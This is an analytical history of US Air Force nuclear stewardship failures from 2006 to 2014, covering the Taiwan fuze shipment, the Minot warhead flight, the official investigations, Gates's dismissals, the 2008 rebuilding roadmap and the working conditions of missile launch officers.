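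The search had already found a fifth assembly in unclassified storage, under the stock number of a different battery. It had come to Hill about a year after the other four, by a similar route. This is the best evidence that the first error was not just one clerk's lapse.

It is unclear how much else was missing. Judicial Watch's *U.S. Military Loses Nuclear Missile Components* repeats a newspaper report that the Air Force could not account for more than 1,000 sensitive components. That figure is second-hand, and "could not account for" may mean that the parts were still in storage but poorly documented.

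Auditors had described most of these faults before. In July 2002 the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found that the Air Force did not follow up effectively on shipments that contractors had not confirmed receiving. Air Force auditors reported in November 2005 that depot staff were not opening and inspecting containers as the rules required. The four fuzes were then at Hill under the wrong label, and they left nine months later. A year after that report, the Pentagon's inspector general found the same failure at the Defense Logistics Agency's depots. In May 2007, when the fuzes were already in Taiwan, another audit found that 20 of 21 items for the Minuteman and the retired Peacekeeper missile were not properly accounted for, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspectors Had Concerns*.

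The response to one audit was typical. In July 2005 auditors reported that EG&G staff were not filing required discrepancy reports. The remedy was to ask the Defense Logistics Agency to follow the procedure. In 2008 Donald found that EG&G staff were still not filing the reports.

### Self-assessment and inspection

Donald wrote that the missile community had a "poorly developed self-assessment culture". In self-assessment, a unit finds, records and corrects its own weaknesses before an inspector does. Unlike visiting inspectors, the people who do the work every day know which steps they skip, but they also have more reason to keep quiet.

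The units had self-inspection programs but recorded few problems. At F. E. Warren, staff recorded a problem only if they had not fixed it within five days. From 2005 to 2007 the maintenance group logged four problems and the logistics squadron seven, too few for anyone to see a pattern. Quality inspectors at Hill's missile maintenance shop recorded no faults in the control of parts in 2007. A few months later Donald's investigators found containers there that were tagged as empty, and at least one held a part.

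When units did record problems, they tended to fix each one and look no further. Minot's bomb wing listed 22 major issues in January 2008, 34 in February and 46 in March, without analyzing the causes. At Malmstrom in 2006, surety inspectors reported that technicians had used the wrong tool and had not tracked their steps, and that their supervisor had not given them a required warning. The inspectors gave "oversight" as the cause of all three faults, and the wing decided that a reminder about procedures was enough. Donald objected to having inspectors assign causes at all, because it relieved the unit of working out why its people had made the mistake.

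Few of the missile units had learned much from Minot either. Two groups at Hill had not received a report on the flight until Donald's team asked how they had responded to it. New rules in January 2008 required crews in the field to fax signed custody forms to an accounting officer. Most of the fax machines at Malmstrom were broken, so the crews emailed forms with typed names instead. A unit that assessed itself well would have bought working fax machines or asked for a different rule.

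Some of Donald's findings may deserve less weight. Most of his 20 investigators came from his own reactor program, and the formal critiques he wanted the Air Force to adopt resemble that program's methods. His team also listed missing dust caps and a broken door hinge, which an inspector could find in almost any large workshop. The stronger evidence is that he found faults auditors had been reporting for six years.

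### Did the two events have one origin?

Donald wrote that the Taiwan shipment and the Minot flight differed in their details but both came from "the gradual erosion of nuclear standards" and from weak oversight by Air Force leaders. Gates drew on this finding when he removed the service's two top leaders in June 2008.

The two events have much in common. In both, people trusted a label or a schedule and did not inspect the object, although the rules required it. Someone who knew that something was wrong gave a warning, and others tried to resolve it by checking records that contained the error. The Air Force had also stopped using two older methods of accounting for individual items, signed handovers in the bomber wings and central serial-number tracking for missile parts.

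But the two errors happened in different ways, which matters for preventing them. At Minot, the controller could have checked a correct record in the software within moments, and any of several crews could have found the warheads with a flashlight. At Hill, the stock record was wrong, so a warehouse worker who shipped the boxes listed as batteries would have been doing the job as the system defined it. Telling that worker to follow the procedure more carefully would help only if the procedure included opening the box.

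"Gradual erosion" also describes the bomber wings better than the depots. Bomber crews drifted into shortcuts that nobody had ordered, whereas the Air Force dismantled its special system for nuclear parts through formal decisions circulated in writing. Air Force leaders were also not in charge of everyone involved. The Defense Logistics Agency ran the warehouse and mishandled the complaint, and an Army command took nearly five months to follow it up. Donald himself wanted officers from both the agency and the Air Force to answer for the failure.

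In *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons and Mistaken Shipment*, Spencer, Ludin and Nelson (2012) broadly agreed with Donald after a year of interviews and workshops at the Air Force's own university. They called both events symptoms of a decline that had lasted most of two decades. They also conceded that a true analysis of root causes was impossible, because nobody can go back, change a decision and see what follows. Institutional decline is also hard to test as a cause because it is broad enough to fit almost any failure in these years.

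The Air Force's decision to reclassify nuclear parts such as the fuzes as ordinary supplies seems to explain the loss of the four fuzes better than a general decline in standards does. The missile wings, which belonged to the same system, had kept their signed handovers for warheads. If general decline alone were the cause, they should have been careless with warheads too. This evidence is only partial, and general decline may well explain why nobody acted on the audits.

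## Mission ownership after the end of Strategic Air Command

Auditors reported faults in the control of missile parts for six years, but nobody with the power to fix them treated nuclear parts as a main concern. The Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management, which Gates appointed in June 2008 under former defense secretary James Schlesinger, thought the same was true of nuclear weapons generally. Its central finding in *The Air Force's Nuclear Mission* (2008) was that no single command in the Air Force owned the nuclear mission.

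A mission has an owner when one sufficiently senior person or command works mainly on it and is responsible for the results. A general who is formally responsible for nuclear weapons but has a dozen other missions may never notice that bomber crews have stopped signing for the weapons. A colonel who works only on nuclear weapons may notice, but would struggle to get money or people that a four-star general wants for a war.

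### One command until June 1992

For more than four decades, Strategic Air Command (SAC) held the Air Force's long-range bombers, land-based missiles, tankers and strategic reconnaissance aircraft under one four-star general. By 1990, that general trained and equipped the crews as head of an Air Force command and would have led them in a nuclear war as a combatant commander. SAC also ran its own schools and inspections. Its inspectors began work with less than an hour's warning. By 2008, units had 72 hours to prepare for inspections that the Air Force called "no-notice."

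The Air Force had serious reasons for breaking up SAC. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and the 1991 Gulf War had exposed SAC's limits. SAC's commander admitted that it "was not prepared to participate in a conventional war of that magnitude". General Merrill McPeak, then the Air Force's chief of staff, thought that any one of bombers, land-based missiles or submarines could deter any rational opponent by itself. In 1993 he called the B-52 a "sunset system".

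In June 1992 the Air Force dissolved SAC and divided its forces:

- **Bombers and reconnaissance aircraft** went to Air Combat Command, which came mostly from the fighter force.
- **Missiles** also went to Air Combat Command, and about a year later to Air Force Space Command.
- **Tankers** went to Air Mobility Command.

A new joint command, US Strategic Command, took over nuclear planning, but the Air Force still trained and equipped the crews.

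The Air Force had some warning that a fighter-dominated command might neglect the bombers. The Defense Science Board recalled that the Air Force had earlier taken transport aircraft and special operations forces away from such a command because they were not getting enough attention there. To protect the bombers from the same neglect, the Air Force put them in Eighth Air Force, a headquarters with a history of strategic bombing dating to World War II.

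This protection gradually disappeared. The Air Force gave Eighth Air Force several non-nuclear missions, cut its staff and moved responsibility for B-52 training, operations and maintenance up to Air Combat Command. US Strategic Command's focus also broadened as it merged with US Space Command in 2002 and took on work in areas such as missile defense and information operations. It had no operational control of any B-52s. The Board concluded that by 2007 no headquarters above the wing was concentrating on the bombers' nuclear mission.

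### How far attention fell

The Board measured attention by finding the most senior person in each organization whose main daily work was nuclear. The table gives its results for the main organizations.

| Organization | 1990 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | Senate-confirmed assistant reporting directly to the secretary | Deputy to an assistant with several missions |
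| Joint Staff | Two-star officer | Colonel or Navy captain |
| Air Force headquarters staff | Two-star general | Colonel |
| Navy headquarters staff | One-star admiral | Mid-level civilian |
| Combatant command for nuclear war | Four-star general (head of SAC) | Colonel or Navy captain |
| Air Force command for the bombers | Four-star general (head of SAC) | Colonel |

This measure exaggerates the fall somewhat. The head of SAC appears twice because he held both posts, so the loss of one person accounts for the two steepest drops. A general who spent a third of his week on nuclear weapons would not count. The force had also shrunk. The United States had more than 9,000 deployed strategic warheads in the late 1980s and planned to have at most 2,200 by 2012, so it might reasonably have assigned fewer generals to them.

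The Board replied that the work had not become simpler in proportion to the cut in forces. By its count, the Air Force had 20 types of nuclear aircraft, missile and weapon in 1990 and still had 13 in 2007. Each type needs its own manuals, spare parts and trained crews, however few weapons remain. Even allowing generously for the smaller force, a drop from generals to colonels in nearly every headquarters at once is large. Each headquarters could justify its own cut, but the Board found little sign that anyone had considered the cuts' combined effect.

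The staff below these people was also short-handed, with 13 of 31 positions empty in the Air Force component of US Strategic Command. At Strategic Command itself, nuclear work was spread across 24 offices, and the most senior officer who did it every day was one rank too junior for the post.

B-52 flight crews and weapons handlers typically told the Board that they spent 5 to 20 percent of their time on the nuclear mission. These are estimates from interviews, but the training program supports them. The course for new B-52 crews at Barksdale had no nuclear flights and only one simulator session, and its instructors were not qualified for nuclear work. Graduates could deploy to Guam for 120 days in a purely conventional role before qualifying for the nuclear one. An experienced aircraft commander told the Board: "The nuclear mission is all about procedures; the conventional mission is about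 operational results."

His remark helps explain the shortcuts at Minot. The Board thought bomber units had come to see handling nuclear weapons as an exercise, in which people took weapons out, loaded them, unloaded them and put them back. Most people in these units had never served on nuclear alert, when crews kept armed bombers ready to take off.

### The warnings of 1995, 1998 and 2006

The Board reprinted passages from three earlier reports that had described this decline.

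In 1995 a Pentagon advisory committee on nuclear surety found that bomber units still showed pride and high competence. It warned that their experience would be "short lived" unless the services deliberately renewed it. The committee expected that commanders and crews with no nuclear background would replace those who left, and that the newcomers' attitudes would reflect their superiors' priorities.

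In 1998 a Defense Science Board task force warned that nuclear expertise was valued less than it had been and called for this to be reversed immediately. It reported a widespread belief in both the Navy and the Air Force that a nuclear career was no longer highly promising, but it still found a high level of expertise in the operational units.

The last of these reports appeared in December 2006, weeks after the fuzes reached Taiwan and eight months before the Minot flight. Another Board task force wrote that senior attention to managing nuclear weapons had been "minimal at best" since the Cold War. Air Force headquarters had reorganized its nuclear staff several times and no longer had an office with "nuclear" in its title.

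The sequence fits a slow process in which headquarters lose interest first and units get by for some years on the experienced people they already have. The 1995 report is useful evidence because it described this process 12 years before Minot. But it gave no date, so a failure in almost any later year would have seemed to confirm it. The three reports are also not fully independent, since all came from the Board or a committee that preceded its surety task force.

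In response to some of these concerns, the Air Force restarted nuclear readiness inspections of its bombers in 1996, and its chief of staff later set up a special directorate for nuclear issues. But according to the Board, leaders welcomed each report and carried out very few of the recommendations with lasting effect.

### The two Schlesinger reports

The Schlesinger task force's report on the Air Force, delivered on 12 September 2008, described an "unambiguous, dramatic, and unacceptable decline" in the service's commitment to the nuclear mission. Nuclear units were now in organizations with other priorities, conventional operations had come first, and more junior people worked with nuclear weapons day to day. Nuclear work had lost standing, and no single command argued for its budget.

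The Schlesinger task force supported this with figures that the Board had not used. Between 1990 and 2007, the budget category for strategic forces fell by about 65 percent after inflation, though the category often included some non-nuclear programs. From 2000 to 2007, bomber navigators with nuclear experience were promoted at rates 4 to 14 percent below the average for comparable Air Force officers. One bomb wing had only 67 percent of its authorized crew chiefs, so it could not fly about a fifth of its training flights.

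The task force's main recommendation was to turn Space Command into an "Air Force Strategic Command" that would hold all the bombers and missiles, though it explicitly rejected bringing SAC back. Eighth Air Force would keep only its bombers, and the Air Force's Nuclear Weapons Center would take over the areas where bases stored warheads. The task force also wanted unannounced inspections, a new school for nuclear operations and a quarterly review of the mission by the service's top leaders.

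The Board had made much the same diagnosis in its own report but preferred a smaller remedy. It considered putting all the Air Force's nuclear forces into one numbered air force, the level of command between a wing and a major command, but decided that the disruption might delay more urgent fixes. It suggested instead that B-52 squadrons take turns working full time on the nuclear mission.

Schlesinger's plan also did not fully fit his task force's own diagnosis. The proposed command would have kept Space Command's satellites and launch work, a large and growing mission in its own right. The Air Force instead created Global Strike Command, which had no space forces.

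*Review of the DoD Nuclear Mission*, which the task force published in December 2008, extended the criticism to the whole department. About 40 offices under the secretary of defense dealt with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, which left the department with "no primary owner" for nuclear deterrence. The main nuclear policy office had taken on space and information operations in 2005 and 2006. A reorganization in 2007 moved it under the official responsible for special operations and abolished a small team that had checked the technical analysis behind nuclear war plans. The post of assistant to the secretary for nuclear, chemical and biological defense had twice been vacant for several years.

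The task force wanted a new assistant secretary for deterrence to take charge of all this. The Board had recommended a similar post in 2006 and again in its report on the Minot flight, under a different title each time.

The task force judged the Navy more favorably than the Air Force because the Navy had kept its commitment to the mission, with some "fraying around the edges". The Navy's Strategic Systems Programs office had managed submarine missiles since 1957 with little change in organization or status, and the Board wanted the Air Force to copy it.

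### From less attention to lost warheads

Both groups argued that expertise declined because senior leaders paid less attention to nuclear weapons. Units with less expertise then let their standards slip, they argued, and weaker standards led to the incidents. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

The loss of senior attention is well documented. The ranks, vacancies and scattered offices are all evidence of it, and there is similar evidence from the Navy staff, even though SAC was an Air Force command.

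It is harder to say how much of the loss of expertise followed from this. Bombers came off daily alert in September 1991, nine months before SAC ended, so crews would have lost that experience under any commander. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan would also have taken up some of their time. But a command that owned the nuclear mission could have protected the training schools. In 1992, 10 of each bomber crew's 12 training flights were nuclear. By 2007, the course for new B-52 crews included no nuclear flights. This was a decision about the syllabus, and Air Combat Command had ordered the shift toward conventional work.

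The inspection record does little to support the claim that standards then fell. The task force printed the number of surety inspections that Air Force units passed each year from 1988. Its figures give these pass rates:

| Period | Passed | Inspected | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–1991, SAC's last full years | 126 | 149 | 85% |
| 1993–1998 | 111 | 130 | 85% |
| 1999–2003 | 52 | 73 | 71% |
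| 2004–2007 | 43 | 49 | 88% |

If these grades were accurate, standards held up for six years after SAC, dipped, and then recovered just before the incidents. In 2006 and 2007, the years of the Taiwan shipment and the Minot flight, units passed all 18 inspections. The task force concluded from the figures that something was wrong with the inspections. It also found that inspectors' average nuclear experience had fallen from 8.5 years in 2003 to 4.9 years in 2007. Units may therefore have passed more often partly because less experienced inspectors missed more problems. This is only a correlation over a few years, but it suggests that lost expertise can hide a fall in standards as well as cause one.

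There is good evidence that weak standards contributed to the Minot incident, because the Board found the same confusion among crews not involved in the flight. The evidence is weaker for Taiwan, where the stock record itself was wrong.

Neither case shows that SAC would have done better. The Board wrote that the nuclear enterprise had performed with the necessary competence "for decades", but gave no count of earlier incidents for comparison. The bomber in the 1966 collision over Spain belonged to SAC, which routinely flew armed bombers at the time. A command devoted to nuclear weapons may handle them more carefully, but it may also have more reasons to fly them.

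### Fixing faults or promoting weapons

In *The Minot Investigations*, Hans Kristensen, a nuclear analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, accepted many of the task force's recommendations but thought it had moved from fixing problems to advocacy. He called the Minot flight a gift to people who wanted to revive a declining mission. He objected most to the December report's proposals for new weapons. The task force wanted the Navy to develop a successor to its nuclear Tomahawk cruise missile. It also wanted the Pentagon to draw up requirements for modernizing or replacing the air-launched cruise missile and the fighters that carry nuclear bombs in Europe.

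Kristensen blamed the instructions from Gates, who had asked the task force both to examine the control of nuclear weapons and to bolster international understanding of the US deterrent's credibility. A panel given the second task would naturally argue for the weapons. He also disputed the meaning of the decline in attention, which he thought had happened because nuclear weapons were no longer central to US security and some parts of the mission were no longer essential.

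The task force thought that careful work and belief in the mission were hard to separate. It linked lapses in procedure to a poor understanding of why the mission mattered, and argued that leaders must make people feel that their work is important and that they are valued for it. Some airmen it met did not see the mission as vital, and many doubted the new official line that it was "number one". They had some reason to doubt it, because repairs to the B-52's electrical systems had been first on Air Combat Command's list of things it could not afford for eight years.

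The Minot flight gives this argument some support because people were careless with missiles that the Air Force was retiring and had decided it no longer needed. But the crew that found the warheads at Barksdale worked in the same bomber force, on the same missiles, and followed the procedure.

New weapons would not solve this problem for long, because every weapon eventually becomes obsolete and someone then has to move it safely. The Board wrote that the country has a large stockpile and will probably have one for a very long time, and that these facts alone justify intense attention to it. This is a sounder reason for care because it does not depend on anyone's view of deterrence. But the Board did not trust it to motivate people by itself, so it also asked national leaders to declare "unequivocally and frequently" that the deterrent was essential.

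Kristensen's criticism is therefore strongest against the proposals for new missiles and aircraft, which had little to do with the six lost warheads. It is weaker against the findings on vacancies, training and rank, because a government that wants fewer nuclear weapons still needs someone senior to look after the ones it has.

### The missile force as a hard case

Attention to the nuclear mission was not enough to make the missile force safe. The Defense Science Board judged that the force had remained "tightly focused" after SAC. Its wings and their headquarters, Twentieth Air Force, did only nuclear work, while bomber crews spent a fraction of their time on it. Yet the fuzes sent to Taiwan were Minuteman missile parts. In 2008 people in the missile force mishandled code components. No Air Force leader told Schlesinger's task force, which learned of the incident from the press. Missile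 crews at Malmstrom later cheated on their tests.

A defender of the ownership argument can point out that the warehouse that lost track of the fuzes did not belong to Twentieth Air Force. Donald had found that the missile force's engineers lacked a "clear major command owner" and that at least four organizations shared responsibility for supporting nuclear equipment. The officer in charge of the missile wings had two stars, while his counterparts for bombers and space had three. Although the launch crews gave the mission their full attention, the people who controlled their parts, budgets and careers worked mostly on other things.

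The cheating is harder to explain by a lack of clear ownership, because Global Strike Command had existed for more than four years when the Air Force disclosed it in January 2014. Independent reviewers found later that year that clear ownership was still missing, so one could argue that the Air Force had never really restored it. But that would make the explanation almost impossible to test, because any new failure could be taken as proof that there had been no real owner.

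The Navy's reactor program is a better test of what a senior owner can prevent. A full admiral ran it and it dealt only with reactors, yet some of its instructors at Charleston cheated. A senior owner can probably prevent neglect that builds up between organizations, such as the gaps in B-52 training and the loss of special controls on missile parts. Whether one can stop people from hiding their mistakes is much less clear, and they may hide more when a powerful superior is watching closely.

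## Accountability at the top and the rebuilding of 2008 to 2010

Before the Air Force reassigned responsibility for its nuclear mission, Gates had to decide who should answer for the neglect. Officials in 2008 used "accountability" for three measures. A commander can punish people who made an error or failed to supervise the work. A superior can remove leaders because their organization failed, even if they made no particular mistake. A superior can also give someone lasting authority over the problem, with the staff to fix it and the duty to report on it.

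These measures can conflict. A depot commander who let stock records decay may also be the person best able to repair them, so firing the commander could slow the repair.

### Gates's case for removing the leaders

On 5 June 2008 Gates announced that he had accepted the resignations of Michael Wynne, the Air Force's civilian secretary, and General T. Michael Moseley, its chief of staff. He gave four reasons, recorded in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing with Secretary Gates from the Pentagon* (2008):

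- The leaders' focus on perhaps their most sensitive mission had drifted.
- They had allowed standards in that mission to fall.
- They had paid more attention only after two internationally sensitive incidents.
- Even then, Gates himself had to step in to get a thorough investigation.

Gates relied heavily on Admiral Donald's report on the fuzes sent to Taiwan. Donald had identified a substantial number of generals and colonels for possible discipline, but Gates thought punishing them might deal with the immediate problems and not the broader ones. Donald had also written that the long decline in nuclear stewardship raised the question of "senior leadership accountability". The public could not check how far Donald's evidence supported the dismissals, because his report was still classified and Gates summarized it only orally, according to 6abc's *Air Force leaders ousted in historic shake-up*.

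Gates said the decline had its roots in decisions made over at least ten years, and he did not claim that Wynne and Moseley had caused it. He expected leaders to find such problems and correct them, or to warn their superiors if they lacked the power to act. Donald had found the deficiencies in a few weeks, so Gates thought people who had run the organization for much longer should have found them too. That standard is demanding but reasonable for the head of a service, because auditors had been reporting some of these faults since 2002.

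The third and fourth reasons are more open to dispute. After the Minot flight, the Air Force had commissioned both Raaberg's investigation and a wider internal review. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that by the time of the dismissals, the service had carried out 41 of about 128 recommendations from the various reviews. It had also created a post for a two-star general with only nuclear duties. The head of Air Combat Command said in March that the service was still debating whether to keep bombers and missiles in separate commands. Gates appointed Donald six days after an Air Force parts manager identified what was in Taiwan, so the service had little time to start its own inquiry.

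Most of that early work concerned bombers, and Donald found that missile units had learned little from Minot, which counts in Gates's favor. Gates said the Taiwan shipment "clearly was the trigger" because it persuaded him that the problems went well beyond the Minot incident.

### The officers below them

Gates left the lower-ranking cases to the new leaders, Michael Donley and General Norton Schwartz. He asked them to decide whether each officer deserved discipline and whether that officer could "be part of the solution".

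They disciplined six generals and nine colonels, all by administrative letter, according to the U.S. Air Force's press release of 25 September, *Air Force Takes Action Against Officers for Donald Report Deficiencies* (2008). Lieutenant General Kevin Sullivan, the service's head of logistics and a former commander of the depot at Hill, received a reprimand. The other five generals received letters of admonishment, a milder rebuke. Five colonels received reprimands, three admonishments and one a letter of counseling. Three of the nine colonels lost their commands.

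The Army also disciplined two brigadier generals at the Defense Logistics Agency, bringing the total to 17 officers, according to the Los Angeles Times (2008). An Army spokesman said neither general was directly responsible for the shipment, but that they had not fully corrected known problems in the supply system.

No general lost a command because of these letters. Three had asked to retire, and another had already moved to a new post at the normal end of his tour. Donley and Schwartz chose to keep the other two, Major General Roger Burg, who commanded the missile wings, and Major General Kathleen Close, who commanded the depot organization at Hill. Both had failed to find and correct weaknesses in the control of sensitive parts, but Donley and Schwartz thought the Air Force needed them to finish the fixes they had begun.

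This was a defensible way to settle the conflict between punishment and repair. It also meant the Air Force treated its generals more gently than many of the people it had disciplined after Minot, where it punished 13 people under military law. Part of the reason is that some people at Minot had skipped required checks, while Schwartz said the officers in the Taiwan case had not intentionally done wrong.

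### Disputes over aircraft and money

Some people in and around the Air Force thought Gates had other reasons. The Air & Space Forces Association's *The Gates Case* (2008) says in its introduction to his remarks that he had repeatedly clashed with both men over issues unrelated to nuclear weapons.

Wynne made the same argument at a press conference on 20 June, which Air Force officials said Gates had told him to skip. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Wynne's Swan Song* summarizes the disputes he described. Wynne wanted more F-22 fighters and opposed deeper personnel cuts. He kept working on synthetic fuel for aircraft after Gates discouraged it, and he insisted on preparing for future wars while Gates wanted full attention on Iraq and Afghanistan. He accepted that Gates was entitled to a secretary "more aligned" with his policies.

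At Gates's briefing, a reporter noted that he had criticized the Air Force's efforts with unmanned aircraft and asked how much such disputes had influenced him. Gates said he had based his decisions entirely on Donald's report. Four days later he told airmen that he would not have felt the need to replace their leaders if the nuclear mission had not seriously declined, Garamone reports in *Gates*.

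Both accounts could be largely true. Gates may not have dismissed the two men over the F-22, but months of argument may have made him less willing to give them a second chance. Wynne had an obvious interest in describing his removal as a policy dispute, as Gates did in denying it. The nuclear failures were serious enough to justify the dismissals by themselves, so the disputes don't prove that Gates used the failures as a pretext. At most, they suggest that he might have kept an Air Force secretary he got on with.

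### The standard Gates applied to his own office

Schlesinger's task force presented its second report on 8 January 2009. It found inattention to nuclear weapons in the Office of the Secretary of Defense similar to what it had found in the Air Force. Gates thanked the panel and "disciplined no one", as the Air & Space Forces Association editorial *Schlesinger's Second Bite* (2009) pointed out.

The editorial comes from an organization that supports the Air Force, but its comparison is fair. Gates removed Wynne and Moseley partly because their attention had drifted, and said he wanted to stress the importance of accountability. Schlesinger also said that the services had "picked up clues over the years" that the department's top leaders were losing interest in deterrence, and had become less interested themselves as a result. If he was right, Wynne and Moseley lost their jobs partly for an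 attitude their service had learned from the department's leaders.

The cases differed in that the Air Force had lost control of weapons and classified parts, while the second report described no comparable event in Gates's office. Much of the decline there also predated his tenure. But he had not excused either Air Force leader on the ground that the problem was old, and the department's 2007 reorganization, which moved nuclear policy further down the hierarchy, took place while he was secretary.

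Gates may have thought that carrying out the panel's 82 recommendations would do more good than finding someone to dismiss. That is a reasonable view, but it could have applied to the Air Force too. His decisions suggest that who lost their jobs depended more on visible incidents than on responsibility for the decline. Leaders who see this have more reason to prevent embarrassing events than to look for slow decay that nobody has noticed.

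### What the Air Force planned to rebuild

On 24 October 2008 the U.S. Air Force's new leadership released its plan, *Reinvigorating the Air Force Nuclear Enterprise*, usually called the roadmap. Major General Donald Alston's team merged seven reviews into 136 findings. More than 40 specialists then spent seven days looking for root causes. One of their methods was to keep asking why a finding had occurred until they reached a cause they thought basic.

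The roadmap identified six themes: fragmented authority, too little investment, fading expertise, weak self-assessment, ineffective ways of finding problems, and a loss of discipline and pride. The primary cause, according to the roadmap, was that leaders at many levels had failed to emphasize the nuclear mission. It also blamed the same reorganizations that earlier investigators had, along with the wars that followed the 2001 terrorist attacks.

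The diagnosis is plausible, but the method could not test it well. Insiders who keep asking why tend to end at a cause they already believe in. This group also mostly worked back from failures, without comparing the units that failed with similar units that had kept good practices under the same leaders.

The roadmap had about 100 action items. The table shows the main ones and the fault each was meant to cure.

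| Change | Fault it was meant to cure |
|---|---|
| Put missiles and nuclear-capable bombers under one new command, Global Strike Command | No single operational command had the nuclear mission as its main work |
| Create a headquarters office, called A10, whose head reports directly to the chief of staff | A lower-level office had to coordinate part-time help from across the staff |
| Set up a Nuclear Oversight Board, led by the secretary and chief of staff, to meet at least quarterly | Leaders had received warnings without making lasting changes |
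| Give the Nuclear Weapons Center responsibility for supporting the weapons and storing them at US bases | Several organizations shared the work of supply, engineering and maintenance |
| Establish positive control of nuclear-related parts | Stock records could be wrong without anyone noticing |
| Have the Air Force inspector general oversee every surety inspection, and add a core team of experienced inspectors | Commands used different standards and missed long-term problems |
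| Rotate B-52 units through periods devoted to nuclear work | Conventional operations had crowded out nuclear training |
| Identify key nuclear jobs and track people with the right experience | People without nuclear experience held important posts |

The A10 office, due by 1 November 2008, would set nuclear policy across the headquarters and vote on the internal boards that prepare the budget. The vote mattered because the old office could identify a missing part or an understaffed unit but had less power to get money to fix the problem.

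Many of these actions are easy to verify, because anyone can check whether an office exists by its deadline. Cultural change was harder to schedule. One item required commanders at all levels to establish a "zero defect" nuclear culture, and its completion date was listed as "enduring".

The Air Force tried to address this with two kinds of score. One would measure whether people had carried out the plan, and the other whether the nuclear mission had become safer, more secure and more effective. The distinction was useful because a unit can finish every action item and still skip checks. But wings and major commands would collect the data themselves each quarter, and Donald had just found that missile units recorded very few of their own problems.

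### Global Strike Command and the case for simpler repairs

Air Force leaders chose the new command at a conference in early October 2008. They planned to activate it by September 2009 and did so in August. In September, the DoD Inspector General's *Status of Recommendations to Improve the Air Force Nuclear Enterprise* (2009) confirmed that the command and the A10 office both existed and had generals in charge.

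Under the plan, Global Strike Command would take Eighth Air Force, with the B-52s and B-2s, and Twentieth Air Force, with the missiles. Eighth Air Force would give up its reconnaissance, cyber, and command and control units to concentrate on bombers. Nuclear-capable fighters in Europe stayed outside the new command.

The roadmap also gave the Nuclear Weapons Center, part of Air Force Materiel Command, responsibility for storing, handling and moving nuclear weapons at bases in the United States. If the Air Force carried out this part of the plan, a breakout crew like Minot's would answer to a different command from the bomber's crew. A separate organization might bring more expertise to storage and provide a more independent check. But the command taking over the bombers would not control the work in the storage areas, where the process that failed in 2007 had begun.

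Before the dismissals, the Defense Science Board feared that a smaller reorganization than this one could "delay, rather than facilitate" the repairs the Air Force already needed. A reorganization takes up the time of the senior people who must also rewrite procedures, fill vacant posts and restore training. The Air & Space Forces Association's *The Nuclear Force Revival* (2009) called creating the new command a "mammoth task".

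The board preferred simpler measures. It wanted nuclear flights restored to the B-52 courses, a general in charge of nuclear work on the operations staff, and real authority for Eighth Air Force over daily B-52 operations. These changes would have left the bombers and missiles in their separate commands.

The board's worry does not seem to have come true for the quickest fixes. By June 2008 the Air Force had returned responsibility for B-52 operations, training and maintenance to Eighth Air Force and restored nuclear training at the B-52 weapons school. The rotation of nuclear duty was due to begin in October, nearly a year before the new command started. The Air Force could make these changes first because they did not depend on the restructuring.

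It is harder to tell whether the reorganization slowed the rebuilding of expertise, which takes years anyway. According to Kristensen's *Defense Science Board*, the board's 2011 review of the rebuilding found progress but also serious problems. The board also recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units, so some of the 2008 remedies had evidently become a burden by then.

### The misconduct cases of 2013

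Two senior officers lost their posts in 2013, five years after the dismissals. One was the general who commanded the missile force, the job Burg had stayed in to fix the force's problems. The general's superiors relieved him after drunkenness and inappropriate behavior on a trip to Russia, according to *Independent Review of DOD's Nuclear Enterprise* (MacDonald, 2014). The other was the deputy head of US Strategic Command, who passed counterfeit gambling chips at a local casino.

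These two removals helped prompt the independent review of 2014, but they are not by themselves further evidence of decay. That would require evidence beyond the misconduct, for example that aides had seen similar behavior before and kept quiet, or that superiors had promoted the men despite known problems. The removals show neither. The men also worked in different organizations, and their offenses had little in common with each other or with skipping a check on a warhead.

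Two cases in one year may look like more than chance, but such clusters are not very surprising over a longer period. Suppose that there are 40 senior nuclear posts and that each holder has a 1 in 200 chance of removal for personal misconduct in any year. These numbers are invented. If the cases are independent, the chance of at least two removals in a particular year is

1 − 0.995⁴⁰ − (40 × 0.005 × 0.995³⁹) ≈ 0.017.

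The chance of this happening in at least one of ten years is then about 1 in 6. Journalists and reviewers also notice the bad year afterward and do not count the quiet ones.

Individual fault is therefore the better explanation unless there is evidence that others tolerated the behavior. The cases still mattered for nuclear surety because both men held positions of great trust, and airmen who faced punishment for small mistakes could reasonably resent such conduct in their superiors. The removals were also the simplest kind of accountability, because each man answered for his own actions.

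A remark by Lieutenant General James Kowalski, then head of Global Strike Command, may be more informative about attitudes in the force. MacDonald quotes a 2013 speech in which he said that "the greatest risk to my force is doing something stupid". She took this as recognition that his crews would probably never have to carry out their assigned mission, which was true of the whole force.

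## Prestige, workload and morale of missile launch officers

Bomber crews never carried out their nuclear mission but could fly conventional ones, whereas launch officers had no other job. By 2013 there was evidence that many launch officers were unhappy. It is less clear which parts of the job made them unhappy, and whether their unhappiness made them less careful.

### A day and night on alert

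Hardison, Rhodes and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying Key Workplace Stressors Affecting Twentieth Air Force*, describe the launch officers' routine in early 2013. Officers came to the base at about 7 a.m. for a planning session and a briefing, then drove to a site in the missile field, which took between 30 minutes and three hours in mild weather. From outside, the site looked like a farmhouse behind a high fence. Guards cleared the two-person crew, who took an elevator down to the control center, relieved the previous crew and closed the blast doors for 24 hours.

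Underground cables connected each center to ten missiles. The crew ran scheduled checks, responded to exercises and dealt with alarms. One officer could sleep in the only bunk while the other kept watch, but many tasks required both, so an alarm at night often meant waking the sleeping officer. If snow delayed the next crew, the shift ran longer.

Officers without special duties did eight alerts a month. With briefings and driving, each alert took about 32 hours, so eight took about 256 hours, compared with about 173 hours in a month of 40-hour weeks. Officers slept for some of that time, though in a bunk underground. The Air Force also required about 12 hours of rest after each alert. Every month officers also had three classroom sessions, a test and a simulator exercise.

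The missile force had 45 control centers, so it needed 90 officers underground at any moment, or 2,700 officer-shifts in a 30-day month. Covering those shifts would take about 340 officers, each working a full schedule of eight.

Much of the equipment was old. Lowther (2015), who served on the team that investigated the Malmstrom cheating, reports in *A year later* that crews drove vehicles with more than 200,000 miles on them to control centers with 1960s-era components. Some of these centers had never been thoroughly cleaned, and they often smelled "like a musty attic".

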